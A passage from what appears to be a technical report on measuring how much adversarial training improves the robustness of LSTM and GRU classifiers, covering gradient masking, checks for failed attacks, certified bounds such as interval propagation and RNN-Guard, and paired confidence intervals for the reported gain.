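Rosenberg and colleagues argue that even a defence that adaptive attackers can weaken is better than none, since it stops simpler attacks and makes the attacker work harder. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks of very limited use. Rosenberg's argument has some force for an operator who faces recycled malware, because catching half of the old examples is useful there. But it does not justify presenting the 48 points as a robustness gain, because the same attacker can compute new examples whenever the defence changes.

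### Gradient masking and saturated gates

Even a new attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients no longer lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the model rounds its input. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model uses random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very deep computations. Seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference relied on such effects.

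Vanishing gradients are the main concern for recurrent classifiers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) associates them with defences that repeatedly feed the output of one computation into the next, in effect creating an extremely deep network. A recurrent classifier does this at every step, even without a defence. A gradient attack may therefore be too weak even against the baseline, as Gong and Poellabauer found with long speech recordings, and the measured gain can be too high or too low.

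LSTM gates add another source of masking. With the symbols of the LSTM equations in the first section, and $h_{t-1}$ held fixed, the cell state responds to the current input as follows:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}=\mathrm{diag}\big(i_t(1-z_t^2)\big)W_z+\mathrm{diag}\big(z_t\,i_t(1-i_t)\big)W_i+\mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1}f_t(1-f_t)\big)W_f$$

The products inside the brackets are elementwise. When the input gate $i_t$ is close to 0 and the forget gate $f_t$ is close to 1, all three terms almost vanish, so the cell keeps its memory and the input barely affects it. The input $x_t$ can also affect the hidden state through the output gate, but that gate's slope $o_t(1-o_t)$ almost vanishes too when $o_t$ is close to 0 or 1.

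This state is part of how an LSTM is meant to work. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) notes that long memory requires forget gates close to 1, and that a gate's gradient vanishes as the gate saturates. Limited numerical precision makes the problem worse, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its argument exceeds about 17, so its computed slope is exactly zero.

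A gate with a small gradient can still open when its input changes by a larger amount. For example, an input gate with the value $\sigma(40x-12)$ is at 0.000006 when $x=0$. Its slope there is 0.00025, so a linear estimate is that raising $x$ to 0.5 would open it by about 0.0001. The gate actually opens almost completely, to 0.9997. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could therefore write to the cell state, but a gradient attack that started at $x=0$ might never find the perturbation that does so.

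Adversarial training could push gates into this range, because anything that makes the training attack fail lowers the training loss. This is still a hypothesis for LSTMs, but an experiment with feed-forward networks shows how much saturated units can exaggerate a network's apparent robustness. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes a sigmoid network trained with a penalty that drove its units towards 0 or 1. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 96.6%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, the computed gradient was exactly zero, so the attack left them unchanged.

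They then made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient and tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%. The apparent gain of 94 points had come entirely from rounding in the gradient computation.

The same fix should work for an LSTM. The developer computes the gradient on a copy whose gate arguments are scaled down, and counts an attack as successful only if the unmodified model misclassifies the input. The developer can also check whether training has saturated the gates by recording the gate values and the share of gradients that are exactly zero, before and after hardening.

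### Checks that reveal a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks for attacks that fail for the wrong reason. The following table gives the ones that matter most for a recurrent classifier:

| Warning sign | What it probably means | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps causes more errors | The search stopped too early | Add steps or adjust their size until the success rate levels off |
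| New random starts cause more errors | Many searches end at poor local maxima | Use at least ten starts and keep the worst result for each input |
| A single step beats many steps | The many-step attack is faulty, or the gradient misleads it | Plot the loss at each step and try smaller steps |
| A larger budget causes fewer errors | The steps overshoot, or the search is stuck | Tune the step size for each budget and keep earlier successes |
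| Some inputs survive an unlimited budget | The search is stuck, unless the allowed changes rule out success | Change the loss or soften the gates |
| Random changes fool the model where gradients fail | The gradient attack misses nearby errors | Start the gradient attack from random points |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | The model masks its gradients, or the white-box examples are old | Rebuild the examples, then try another loss or a substitute's gradients |

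The last sign appears in the malware study, where the black-box attack succeeded more often than the ordinary white-box attack after adversarial training (88% versus 52%). An attacker who knows the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box test must have been too weak. A reader could have seen this from the two rates alone, without knowing where the white-box examples came from. The adaptive attack succeeded 89% of the time, which resolves the contradiction.

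Comparing averages can miss such failures. If the gradient attack succeeds on 60 of 100 sequences and the black-box attack on 50, the gradient attack looks stronger, as expected, but the black-box attack may have succeeded on 20 sequences where the gradient attack failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attacks on each input. They expect very few cases in which only the black-box attack succeeds, and suggest looking for what these cases have in common.

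A black-box attack can also be the weaker test. The attack in the 2017 malware paper fooled an undefended support vector machine on only 70.90% of the detected malware, leaving 29% of the adversarial sequences detected, more than twice the share for the adversarially trained LSTM. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the support vector machine and the GRU used as the substitute, so the figure reflects how well the substitute fitted the target. A white-box attack might have removed the support vector machine's advantage over the LSTM.

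The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. On common image datasets, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They see few realistic cases in which an attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. For long sequences, a developer with limited time can first run the longer attack on a random sample. If it finds no errors there that the shorter one missed, the shorter attack is probably sufficient.

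For random changes, their list suggests at least 10,000 tries per input. For a classifier of program calls, the developer can run an even stricter check by trying every way to add a single call. A window of 140 calls has 141 places for a new one, so with 314 call types there are 44,274 possible additions. The developer can try all of them on a few hundred windows. If this search finds an error that the gradient attack missed when limited to one added call, the attack is choosing calls or positions poorly.

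The check with an unlimited budget also works when the attacker may only add calls. Without a limit, added calls can fill nearly a whole window, so an attack that still fails is probably faulty. For network packets, the developer first has to let the attack change every feature.

### Finding the fault in a failed attack

Guidelines alone have not prevented weak tests. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite a finding that 13 defences published after Carlini and colleagues' list again reported too much robustness. They turned six common faults into automatic checks, to run in this order:

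1. On a small sample, look for gradients that are exactly zero or cause an error. If a component has no usable derivative, replace that derivative with a simple approximation in the backward pass only.
2. On the same sample, measure the loss at 100 random points very close to each input. If it varies by 10% or more on average, average the loss over several random draws during the attack.
3. Run the full attack, and check whether it passed through a successful input but returned a later, unsuccessful one. If so, keep the best input found along the way.
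4. Check whether the loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. If so, increase the number of steps or their size.
5. Look for examples that fool the simplified model used for the attack but not the complete defence. If there are any, include the missing parts in the attack.
6. If the attack still fails, remove the budget on a small sample. If it fails even then, change the loss.

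The third fault is easy to overlook because it is in the software. Pintor and colleagues examined the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks and found that all four versions of projected gradient descent returned the last input instead of the best one. A developer who uses one of these libraries could therefore record a successful attack as a failure, on either model.

The fifth check applies to a detector such as sequence squeezing. An attack on the LSTM alone may produce many sequences that fool the LSTM but that the detector catches by comparing each one with its simplified version. This only tests the detector against an attacker who does not know about it. To cover an attacker who does, the test needs an attack that also keeps the LSTM's confidence values for each sequence and its simplified version close together, as the adaptive attack in the malware study did.

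Most of these checks assume numerical inputs. For words and program calls, the gradient only ranks possible replacements or additions, and the developer has to test each choice by running the model. Instead of adding steps, the developer can try more candidates at more positions, and can visit the positions in random order in place of a random start.

### When the checks find nothing

A model can pass the usual checks even when it appears robust only because of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using a defence that adds random noise inside an image network. The defence had none of five common signs of masking, such as random changes that succeed as attacks or single-step attacks that beat many-step ones.

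In a comparison of adversarially trained networks with and without random noise, one version of the noise raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 50.94% to 60.60%, with a budget of 4/255 per colour value. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at every step, accuracy with this noise fell to 44.50%, more than six points below the network without noise. Every version of the noise tested did worse than the network without it under this averaged attack.

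The same mistake is possible with an LSTM that adds noise to its input or keeps dropout, which randomly switches off units, active during testing. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random numbers and confirming that the attack succeeds against the resulting fixed model. If it still fails, the attack itself probably needs repair, since randomness can't be the cause. Once it works, the developer can switch the randomness back on and average each gradient over more draws until the success rate stops rising.

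## Proving a minimum level of robustness

An attack can pass every check in the previous section and still miss an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof that the model classifies every allowed version of an input correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof, so for the same inputs and allowed changes,

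$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

For an input in the gap between the two limits, the attacks failed but robustness is unproven. The input may be robust, or a better attack may fool the model.

The same limits apply to the robustness gain. If $C_0$ and $A_0$ are the baseline's certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and $C_1$ and $A_1$ are those of the hardened model, then

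$$C_1-A_0\;\le\;\text{true gain}\;\le\;A_1-C_0$$

If $C_1$ is higher than $A_0$, the hardened model is certainly more robust on these inputs, and no future attack can change that.

### Interval bounds through an LSTM

A proof has to cover all allowed changes at once, even when there are far too many to try. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Researchers first used it on image networks. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, extended it to LSTMs and to words. An LSTM needs four rules:

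1. **Input.** If $S_i$ contains word $i$ and its substitutes, coordinate $j$ of the word's vector lies between $\min_{w\in S_i} v(w)_j$ and $\max_{w\in S_i} v(w)_j$. These ranges form the smallest box around the substitutes' vectors.
2. **Affine layers.** For $Wx+b$, where each input has midpoint $m$ and half-width $r$, the output has midpoint $Wm+b$ and half-width $|W|r$. Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
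3. **Sigmoid and tanh.** Both functions always rise, so the ends of the input range give the ends of the output range.
4. **Products.** If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$, and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$, the smallest and largest of the four products $l_al_b$, $l_au_b$, $u_al_b$ and $u_au_b$ are the limits of $ab$.

The second and third rules give the ranges of the gates and the candidate input. The fourth gives the ranges of $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$ and $z_t\odot i_t$, which add up to the range of the new cell state. The calculation continues this way up to the class scores. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

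For example, suppose that a single LSTM unit starts with $c_0=0$. At every step, its forget gate lies between 0.6 and 0.9, its input gate between 0.3 and 0.5, and its candidate input between −0.2 and 0.4. The four products of input gate and candidate are −0.06, 0.12, −0.10 and 0.20, so $c_1$ lies between −0.10 and 0.20. At the second step, the forget gate multiplies this range. The products are −0.06, 0.12, −0.09 and 0.18, which gives a range from −0.09 to 0.18. Adding the new input gives a range from −0.19 to 0.38 for $c_2$. With the same gates at every step, the range continues to widen:

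| Step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cell state | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.41 | −0.65 | −0.88 |
| Highest cell state | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| Width | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 2.64 |

In a real LSTM, a wider range for the cell state also widens the range for the hidden state, which widens the ranges for the gates at the next step, so the ranges can grow faster than this.

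### Where the intervals lose precision

Some of this growth is real, because an attacker who can change more words can do more damage. The rest comes from treating all the ranges as independent. The same word determines both the input gate and the candidate. If the word that raises the candidate to 0.4 also lowers the gate to 0.3, the product of 0.20 can never occur, but the interval still includes it.

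The box around the substitutes also contains points that match no word, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If the score is negative at one of these points, the proof fails even if no substitution causes an error.

Recurrence can make a small loss of precision grow exponentially. Suppose that a network without tanh multiplies its two hidden values at every step by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&-0.7\\0.7&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

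This turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 1%. If an attacker changes each starting value by up to 0.01, neither value is ever off by more than 0.015. But the rule for affine layers uses $|W|$, so the half-width it computes grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step, reaching 0.29 after ten steps and exceeding 1 after fourteen. Since tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, a range that wide would be useless for bounding a tanh network's hidden state.

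Interval bounds have one clear advantage over gradient attacks, because they remain valid when gates saturate. The interval for the nearly shut gate $\sigma(40x-12)$ in the previous section includes values close to 1, so the proof accounts for the possibility that the gate opens.

### Training a network to be provable

Jia and colleagues allow an attacker to replace any number of words in a film review, each with one of up to eight near neighbours. They take these neighbours from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic word substitution but fix the list for each position in advance, so that an attacker cannot drift away from a word's meaning by replacing it repeatedly. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least $10^{31}$ allowed versions, and one has $10^{271}$.

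Giving all synonyms the same vector, which seems a simpler way to guarantee robustness, would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, because synonyms form long chains. This group would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Instead, they trained the network to keep the bound itself small:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,\overline{L}(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

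Here $\overline{L}$ is the upper bound on the loss given by the interval calculation, and $\kappa$ is its weight. This objective reduces an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training reduces only a lower bound. When $\overline{L}$ is small, the true worst loss must therefore be small too.

During the first 20 epochs of the LSTM's training, the boxes grew from single points to their full size and $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 0.8. The network also learned a transformation of the word vectors, which it applied before drawing the boxes, so that substitutes would fit into smaller boxes. Without this step, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on development data. The effect of the schedule is less clear. Starting with full-size boxes reduced the LSTM's certified accuracy on development data from 62.5% to 43.7%, but starting with both full-size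 boxes and the full $\kappa$ gave 62.0%.

Jia and colleagues deleted out-of-vocabulary words from the reviews because a network could have obtained a high certified accuracy by relying on them. These words had no substitutes, so the assumed attacker could not alter them.

The table shows the results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The first number in each cell is the accuracy in percent under a genetic search, and the second is the certified accuracy:

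| Network | Ordinary training | With four altered copies of each review | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| Convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

The paper's headline figures of 8%, 35% and 75% are for the convolutional network. The LSTM scores about ten points lower after bound-based training. Jia and colleagues attribute this to looseness in the bounds, which can build up over the LSTM's long chain of computations. Even so, the LSTM's true robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 63.0% and 64.7%, and its gain over ordinary training is between 56.1 and 64.7 points.

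For the LSTM trained with altered copies, the gain could be anywhere from −6.9 to 33.0 points. The copies were made by random substitution, so this is not a test of adversarial training. Jia and colleagues left that out because they considered a search at every training step too slow. Using more copies, up to 64 per review, did not help the convolutional network much, and its accuracy under attack remained far below the accuracy achieved with bound-based training.

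Training for the guarantee lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Its accuracy on unaltered training reviews was only 86%, so it was underfitting. The paper gives no such comparison for the LSTM, whose clean accuracy must be at least as high as its 64.7% under attack. An LSTM trained with Dong and colleagues' convex hull method later scored 14 points higher than 64.7% under a genetic search, but without a guarantee against stronger searches.

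Bound-based training took two to four times as long per epoch as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds for the convolutional network, while the genetic search took over three hours on the same reviews.

The remaining errors were also different. The convolutional network's confidence in the right class had exceeded 70% for only 14% of the reviews on which the attack succeeded, compared with 92% after ordinary training. The attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed completely. An operator could therefore catch many of the remaining errors by sending low-confidence reviews to a person.

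### A memory task with 100% certified accuracy

Jia and colleagues constructed an artificial task to test whether an LSTM can be provably robust and still retain information over many steps. The network reads three to ten words and must decide whether the first and last are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 sequences, an LSTM with 300 units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

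The rules for gates suggest how this is possible. If the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate stays near 1 for every middle word, the cell state's range hardly widens, whatever those words are. The result shows that tight bounds are possible for a recurrent model.

The artificial task is much easier than classifying reviews, because the network can ignore every word the attacker controls. An LSTM that ignored those words in a review would lose information it needs, since sentiment depends on words throughout the review. Even on the artificial task, training got stuck unless the first 50 epochs used only the ordinary loss.

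### Linear bounds with POPQORN

An interval does not record which inputs caused a value to rise or fall. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, keep this information by placing each nonlinear function between two linear ones. A sigmoid or tanh needs two straight lines. An LSTM also multiplies gates by other values, so the products $\sigma(v)\,z$ and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ need two planes of the form

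$$\alpha v+\beta z+\gamma$$

one above the product and one below it throughout the possible range. A gradient search finds suitable values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

The method then works backward from a class score. It replaces each nonlinear function with its upper or lower plane, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until only the inputs remain. If each step may change by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ distance, the upper limit on the score of class $j$ is

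$$\sum_{t}w_t^\top x_t+\varepsilon\sum_t\|w_t\|_q+b,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where $w_t$ and $b$ come from the planes. The lower limit has the same form with a minus sign before $\varepsilon$. A binary search finds the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the true class certainly keeps the highest score.

In the rotating hidden state example, this method multiplies the matrices for all the steps before taking absolute values, so the bound is exact. With real gates, each plane adds some error.

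Ko and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks that read handwritten digits in several steps. For LSTMs with 32 units, the average L-infinity distances were as follows:

| Steps | Proven safe | CLEVER-RNN estimate | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

With four steps, the attack needed changes about 13 times as large as those proven safe, and with fourteen, 32 times as large. As the number of steps increases, the changes proven safe get smaller while those the attack needs get larger, so we can't tell from these figures whether the longer LSTM is more or less robust.

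The calculations are also slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about four hours with four steps and a day with fourteen. This version of the method would probably be too slow for a network that reads 140 program calls at a time.

The bounds can be more useful for a single step. Ko and colleagues calculated how far one step could safely change while all the others stayed fixed. In pen strokes, later points could safely change more than earlier ones, since changing an early point also shifts every point after it. In questions, the most sensitive words included "name" and "mountain", which indicate what the answer should be. These distances could help a developer decide where to direct an attack, but they give no guarantee when an attacker changes several steps together.

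### Changes at every step with RNN-Guard

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) aims to prove robustness when an attacker changes all the steps at once. The paper describes its method as the first certified defence of this kind for recurrent networks, but the formula in POPQORN and the word boxes of Jia and colleagues already allow changes at every step. *RNN-Guard* contributes a more precise bound and a way to train on it.

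The method starts from a zonotope, which describes a set of hidden states as

$$\alpha_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\epsilon_i,\qquad -1\le\epsilon_i\le1$$

Two hidden values that depend on the same input share the same $\epsilon_i$, so affine layers preserve the connection between them exactly. For tanh, the method encloses the curve between two parallel lines, which is less accurate over a wider input range. When the range grows from [0, 1] to [0, 2], the vertical gap between the lines grows from 0.08 to 0.28, and the enclosure reaches 1.25 at the upper end, although tanh never exceeds 1.

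Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the ordinary interval, which for this example ends at 0.96, and keep the overlap of the two sets. For one LSTM with 32 units, tested on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, this raised certified accuracy from 6.80% to 14.81%. Checking the whole test set of about 4,800 samples took 74 seconds with or without this step. A GRU's certified accuracy rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%. They attribute the smaller gain to the GRU having fewer nonlinear functions.

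They then trained networks on the bound and compared them with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. The attacker may change every coordinate of every word vector by up to 0.03. For LSTMs with 32 units on the film reviews, the accuracies in percent and the training times were:

| Training | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | Adaptive attack | Certified | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
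| Ordinary | 75.24 | 44.70 | 30.32 | 0.41 | 9.4 |
| Single-step adversarial | 75.89 | 62.23 | 54.26 | 1.00 | 23.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 75.95 | 62.14 | 46.89 | 0.65 | 152.7 |
| RNN-Guard | 73.94 | 67.61 | 56.80 | 65.29 | 3,486.6 |

RNN-Guard gave the LSTM the best result under both attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and took about 23 times as long as training with projected gradient descent. It compared less favourably on Yelp restaurant and business reviews, where the LSTM's clean accuracy fell from 79.83% to 72.39%. Its accuracy under the projected gradient descent attack was 68.53%, about three points below that of the adversarially trained LSTM. Each epoch took nearly 13 hours, compared with 42 minutes for training with projected gradient descent.

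The adaptive attack, an automatic tool that searches over combinations of attack methods and losses, is also a useful test of ordinary adversarial training. On Rotten Tomatoes, training with projected gradient descent raised the accuracy of the four LSTMs and GRUs by 11 to 17 points under projected gradient descent and by 7 to 17 points under the adaptive attack. Single-step training was less reliable. It raised the accuracy of a GRU with 64 units by 7 points under projected gradient descent but lowered it by 11.5 points under the adaptive attack.

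Training on a bound that covers too few of the attacker's possible changes can also reduce robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained other LSTMs with two earlier methods, whose bounds assume that the attacker changes only one step. On the film reviews, with 32 units each, these LSTMs kept 38.9% and 36.2% accuracy when projected gradient descent attacked all steps, while the ordinary LSTM kept 44.7%.

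### A contradiction in the certified results

The last row of the table contains a contradiction. If 65.29% of the inputs are proven safe, no attack within the same limits can reduce accuracy below 65.29%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 56.80%. This attack reduced accuracy below the proven minimum for all eight RNN-Guard networks that Zhang and colleagues tested against it, by 2 to 40 points.

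RNN-Guard's training does not seem to cause the discrepancy, because a plain recurrent network trained with projected gradient descent also has it, with 49.82% certified accuracy but only 29.54% accuracy under the adaptive attack. The attack may have made larger changes than the proof allowed, the two tests may have used different inputs, or the certification may contain an error. If the attack exceeded the limits, the comparison between training methods is still informative, because all the networks were tested with the same attack.

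A developer can detect such problems by attacking every certified input. If any attack succeeds, either it broke the limits or the proof is wrong, and inspecting the altered input will usually show which.

Changing each coordinate of a word vector by 0.03 usually produces a vector that matches no word, so these certificates guarantee little against an attacker who replaces words. Zhang and colleagues call extending their method to words a challenging problem. Jia and colleagues' boxes handle substitutions and might serve as the starting point for a zonotope. Multiplying Bouri and Saoud's single-step LSTM bounds across all steps would also give a guarantee for the whole sequence, but probably a very loose one.

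### CLEVER scores are estimates

The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change that causes an error, without running an attack. Ko and colleagues adapted it to recurrent networks. Let $g$ be the score of the true class minus that of a wrong class. Their CLEVER-RNN score is

$$\min\left\{\frac{g(x)}{\sum_t L_t},\;\varepsilon_0\right\},\qquad L_t=\max_{x'}\left\|\frac{\partial g(x')}{\partial x_t}\right\|_q$$

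where the maximum covers all sequences within $\varepsilon_0$ of $x$ at each step. If $g$ changes by at most $L_t$ for each unit of change at step $t$, an attacker needs at least this distance to bring it to zero.

This would be a proof if it used the true values of $L_t$, but the method estimates them from a sample of gradients. If the sample misses a narrow region where a gate opens suddenly, the estimated $L_t$ is too small and the network appears more robust than it is. Ko and colleagues' own results include a score that is too high. For a plain recurrent network with 14 steps and 64 units, the average CLEVER-RNN score in the L1 distance was 2.60, but their attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.11. A real lower limit could not exceed the attack's distance.

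Raj and colleagues list CLEVER among the "certified robustness metrics" in their comparison of a convolutional network, an LSTM and a random forest for intrusion detection. They do acknowledge that such scores are estimates without guarantees. However, their formula is not the CLEVER estimate:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\|x_i-x_j\|_2$$

This is the average distance between $N=100$ test samples of the same class. It does not depend on the classifier's scores or gradients, so apart from chance in drawing the samples, it is the same for all three models. Adversarial training would not change it either, so a developer who used it to measure the gain in robustness would always find zero.

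The score also doesn't measure the distance to another class. A class could consist of two clusters that are far apart, each right beside harmless traffic, and still score highly. In Raj and colleagues' data, attacks did tend to do less damage to classes with higher scores. Brute-force traffic scored above 8 and was hardly affected, while several kinds of network scanning scored below 1.5 and became much harder to detect. This pattern is a property of the dataset and doesn't show which classifier is safer.

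### When the bounds are too loose to measure the gain

The certified accuracies of adversarially trained networks depend heavily on how tight the bound is for each network. Zhang and colleagues trained two plain recurrent networks on film reviews with projected gradient descent. Certified accuracy was 49.8% for the network with 32 units and 9.0% for the one with 64, although both kept 67% accuracy when attacked with projected gradient descent. The larger network may be less robust, but a looser bound is at least as likely to explain its lower certified accuracy.

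The limits from the start of this section show when the bound is useful. The table applies them to networks that Zhang and colleagues hardened with projected gradient descent, using the same attack for the upper limits. All accuracies are in percent, and the true gain must lie between the two values in the last column:

| Network and reviews | Baseline under attack | Hardened under attack | Hardened, certified | Possible gain in points |
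|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units, Yelp | 13.4 | 71.4 | 29.6 | 16.2 to 71.4 |
| LSTM, 64 units, Yelp | 33.6 | 72.5 | 0.4 | −33.1 to 72.5 |
| LSTM, 32 units, Rotten Tomatoes | 44.7 | 62.1 | 0.7 | −44.1 to 61.7 |
| GRU, 32 units, Rotten Tomatoes | 47.2 | 64.6 | 0.1 | −47.1 to 64.6 |

Only the first row proves that adversarial training made the network more robust, assuming the certification is correct. Zhang and colleagues hardened 12 networks in this way, and the same calculation proves a gain for three of them, each with 32 units. It does not show whether the other nine became more robust, although the attacks suggest that they did.

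Certified accuracy is also an unfair basis for comparing adversarial training with bound-based training, because only the latter trains the network's weights to make the bound tight. The difference of nearly 65 points between the two LSTMs on Rotten Tomatoes therefore reflects both how robust they are and how easily their robustness can be proved. Under the two attacks, the LSTMs differed by 5 and 10 points.

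A developer who needs a guarantee for an LSTM can train on the bound from the start and accept lower clean accuracy. To measure the gain from ordinary adversarial training, the developer can calculate bounds for a smaller perturbation budget, for shorter sequences, or for an attacker who controls only a few steps. If certified accuracy is still near zero, the developer has to measure the gain with attacks instead.

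When the allowed changes are few enough, as with a single added program call or a few substitutions in a short sentence, running both models on every altered input is also a proof. It gives each model's exact robust accuracy against those changes, and therefore the exact gain on the tested inputs.

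## Calculating the uncertainty and reporting the gain

Even an exact measurement of the gain holds only for the tested sequences and the two trained networks. Other test sequences, another training run or new random starts for the attack would have given a different number. Each source of variation needs its own remedy, because testing more sequences does not correct for an unusual training run, and repeating the training does not correct for an attack that stops too early.

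### Testing both models on the same sequences

Suppose that a developer attacks 1,000 sequences on each model and finds that robust accuracy rises from 20% to 32%. Both models get the same original sequences, although the altered versions differ because the developer runs the attack afresh on each model. The results fall into four groups:

| | Hardened model correct under attack | Hardened model wrong under attack |
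|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct under attack | 170 | 30 |
| Baseline wrong under attack | 150 | 650 |

The hardened model newly withstands the attack on $b=150$ sequences and newly fails on $c=30$. With $n=1{,}000$, the gain and its standard error are

$$\hat g=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The gain is 12 points and the standard error is $\sqrt{180-14.4}/1000$, or 1.29 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, either way, so it runs from 9.5 to 14.5 points.

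A developer who ignored the pairing would calculate the uncertainty of each accuracy separately and combine the two:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{1000}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{1000}}=0.0194$$

This gives about 3.8 points either way. With a separate set of sequences for each model, the developer would need about 2,300 per model to get the narrower interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free", since it requires no additional data. Pairing narrows the interval because some inputs are hard for both models and others easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

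The two accuracies alone don't determine the paired interval. *Decision Models* (2026), which compares model configurations on 1,000 cases, gives all four counts for every pair. Two of its comparisons show the same 1.5-point difference. In one, 27 cases had different outcomes, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5 points. In the other, 71 cases had different outcomes, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 3.0 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

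If a paper omits the counts but gives a precise p-value from McNemar's test, a reader can often recover them. The test divides the difference between $b$ and $c$ by its standard error under the assumption of no real difference:

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

so $b+c=(n\hat g/z)^2$. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, apply this to 60 matched pairs of hospital patients with death rates of 70% and 50% and a p-value of 0.023. The value of $z$ is 2.27, so about 28 pairs had different outcomes, 20 in one direction and 8 in the other. The interval for the 20-point difference runs from 3.5 to 37 points.

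In the robustness example, $z$ is 8.9 and every version of the test gives a tiny p-value, but the choice of version matters when few outcomes change. For 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports a p-value of 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. The paper recommends the mid-p version because the exact test misses too many real differences.

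### Related sequences and small test sets

These formulas assume that the sequences are independent. Overlapping windows from one recording, or connections from one attack session, are close to being copies of each other. Let $d_i$ be 1 for a newly withstood sequence, −1 for a newly lost one and 0 otherwise. Miller's correction first adds up the deviations within each group $k$ of related sequences:

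$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i\in k}(d_i-\hat g)\Big)^2}$$

If the 1,000 sequences came from 100 recordings, with ten near-identical windows each, the interval would widen from ±2.5 to ±8 points. Miller found that correcting the standard error roughly tripled it on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Intervals based on the normal distribution can also fail on small test sets, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns. In the vehicle study discussed earlier, 99.5% accuracy meant 188 correct answers out of 189. The usual formula gives an interval from 98.4% to 100.5%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. Wilson's method keeps the interval within that limit and gives 97.1% to 99.9%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the sequences in that study overlap. For paired differences on small samples, *Alternative Confidence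 Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites simulations in which Tango's method was among the best.

### Random starts of the attack

An attack with random starts may succeed on a sequence in one run and fail in the next. If $q_i$ is the chance that sequence $i$ survives a complete run of the attack, including all its restarts, this randomness adds the following standard error to robust accuracy:

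$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}$$

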